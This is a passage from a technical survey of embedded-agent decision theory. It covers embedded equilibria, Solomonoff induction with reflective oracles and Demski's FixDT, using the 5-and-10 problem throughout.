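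Meulemans and colleagues prove a general result of this kind for settings where the agents have to learn their rewards. For any environment and any deterministic policies, some beliefs make those policies a subjective embedded equilibrium. Taking the 5 every day is therefore an equilibrium, and so is any other fixed routine, however bad. They conclude that agents need robust exploration, and that the value of information often doesn't provide enough. They mention Thompson sampling as a candidate but leave adapting it to future work. It isn't obvious how to adapt it, because the randomly drawn hypothesis would usually be the first universe in the table, which gives no payoff for the 10.

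A further difficulty arises in an exact equilibrium, where the agent may have become certain of its act, leaving probabilities conditional on any other act undefined. Meulemans and colleagues define these probabilities as limits. In a single round between twins, they take a series of beliefs in which both cooperate with probability 1 − ε and both defect with probability ε, and let ε shrink to zero. The probability that the other player defects, given that the agent defects, is ε/ε = 1 throughout the series and therefore in the limit, so cooperation is the best choice. But a different series also converges to certain mutual cooperation. If the agent defects alone with probability ε, and both cooperate otherwise, the other player is certain to cooperate when the agent defects, so defection is best. Like the axioms that take conditional probability as basic, the limit gives the untaken act a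 value without determining which value is right.

Their stricter concept, the embedded equilibrium, removes this freedom by giving all players the same distribution, which specifies what would follow from an action that is not taken. The distribution comes from outside, for instance from a designer who knows that the players are copies.

### Learning a rule that covers only part of the world

*Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026) studies prediction without an agent that acts. Ordinary Solomonoff induction averages over all hypotheses that a program can, in a certain sense, describe, but no program can compute the resulting forecasts. With a reflective oracle, the best predictor ξ is one of the hypotheses it averages over, and so is any hypothesis computable from its forecasts.

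This helps with rules that cover only part of a sequence. Suppose every even bit repeats the bit before it, while the odd bits follow no rule at all. Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane had shown that the ordinary Solomonoff predictor can fail to learn this. Kusum proves that ξ always learns it, with the following argument:

1. Define a hypothesis that follows the rule on even bits and copies ξ's own forecasts on odd bits.
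2. This hypothesis is computable from ξ's forecasts, so it belongs to the class.
3. ξ gives every sequence at least a fixed fraction of the probability that this hypothesis gives it. The hypothesis can therefore outperform ξ by only a limited total amount.
4. Each time ξ is unsure of an even bit, it falls further behind. It can be noticeably unsure only finitely often, so its probability for the correct even bit tends to 1.

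The result also covers rules that give only a range for the probability of the next bit. The expected total squared distance between ξ's forecasts and the permitted ranges is finite, with a bound that grows with the length of the rule's description.

One could apply this theorem to an agent by treating its acts as the bits without a rule and their payoffs as the bits with a rule. The payoff forecasts would then become accurate no matter how the agent chose its acts. But the theorem concerns only the sequence that actually occurs. If the agent takes the 10 only finitely many times, accurate forecasts for the 5 are enough to satisfy the theorem.

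Kusum also proves that ξ is calibrated on every sequence. If ξ keeps making forecasts in a given range, the average of those forecasts approaches the frequency of 1s among the bits they predict. Logical inductors have a weaker guarantee when answers arrive late, whereas ξ receives each bit before predicting the next.

### Choosing among predictions that would come true

An agent can often make any of several predictions about its own action, each of which would come true if the agent believed it. *FixDT* (Demski, 2023) describes a decision theory in which the agent decides by choosing among such predictions. Garrabrant came up with the name, which is short for fixed-point decision theory, and contributed many of the ideas.

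A FixDT agent starts with a function b in place of a single set of probabilities. Given probabilities p, b(p) is what the agent thinks would happen if it believed p. The agent then adopts probabilities that meet two constraints:

- **Epistemic:** b(p) = p, so believing p would not make p wrong.
- **Instrumental:** among the probabilities that pass this test, p has the highest expected utility.

If an agent's predictions about its own actions are self-fulfilling, it should choose the prediction with the highest expected payoff. In the choice between the 5 and the 10, let p be the agent's probability that it will take the 10, and suppose that its hardware takes the 10 with exactly that probability. Every p from 0 to 1 then passes the first test. The expected payoff is 5 + 5p, so the agent chooses p = 1 and takes the 10. It is certain of its act, but it doesn't divide by zero, because it calculates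 the value of the 5 from a different self-prediction, p = 0. The agent needs no separate step to select an act, because its hardware acts on the prediction it chooses.

Demski requires b to be continuous, which guarantees that at least one p passes the first test. Similarly, continuous trades guarantee that suitable prices exist for a logical inductor.

Two agents can cooperate in this way. If one believes that the other's probability of cooperating is tied to its own, it can choose a prediction in which both cooperate, and if that belief is right, the other will do the same. Demski thinks this is little better than what EDT offers, because no theory explained how agents would learn that they are linked. In later work by Meulemans and colleagues, twin agents do learn this, but only with a suitable prior.

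The main weakness of FixDT is that an agent may not learn what it controls. Suppose it gives weight 0.9 to the true function, b(p) = p, and weight 0.1 to a false one, b(p) = p/2. The weighted average is 0.95p, and the only p that passes the first test is 0. The agent therefore expects to take the 5, and it does. Both functions predict this, so the false one keeps its weight. *FixDT* compares this with the problem of untaken actions, in which a rich trader's bets against the 10 never take effect.

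Some self-predictions are easier to learn. Suppose the hardware amplifies the agent's predictions, so that an agent that expects to take the 10 with probability 0.9 takes it with probability 0.95. Hypotheses that push the agent's probability towards 1 then do better than those that leave it alone, and the agent can discover that it controls the act. Near an attractive point like this one, the actual probability is closer to the point than the predicted probability. Near a repulsive point, the actual probability is further away, and hypotheses that favour the point lose weight.

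Forecasters may be drawn toward the bad predictions. Demski imagines a news network whose forecasts of bank runs help to cause them. Each week there are about 5 per cent more runs than the network forecast, so honest reporters keep raising their forecasts and the runs keep increasing. The network could cut every forecast by 10 per cent, but its figures would no longer be honest probabilities, and viewers could learn to add the 10 per cent back.

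A designer could build hardware that shifts an agent's probabilities for its own acts towards better ones before carrying them out. Only the best acts would then be consistent with what the agent expects. Demski objects that the hardware would then be making the decision, and might as well choose the best act directly, as in ordinary decision theory. Demski considers Oesterheld's method of testing hypotheses by their promises perhaps the best remedy for the problem of untaken actions, but has no specific proposal for combining it with FixDT.
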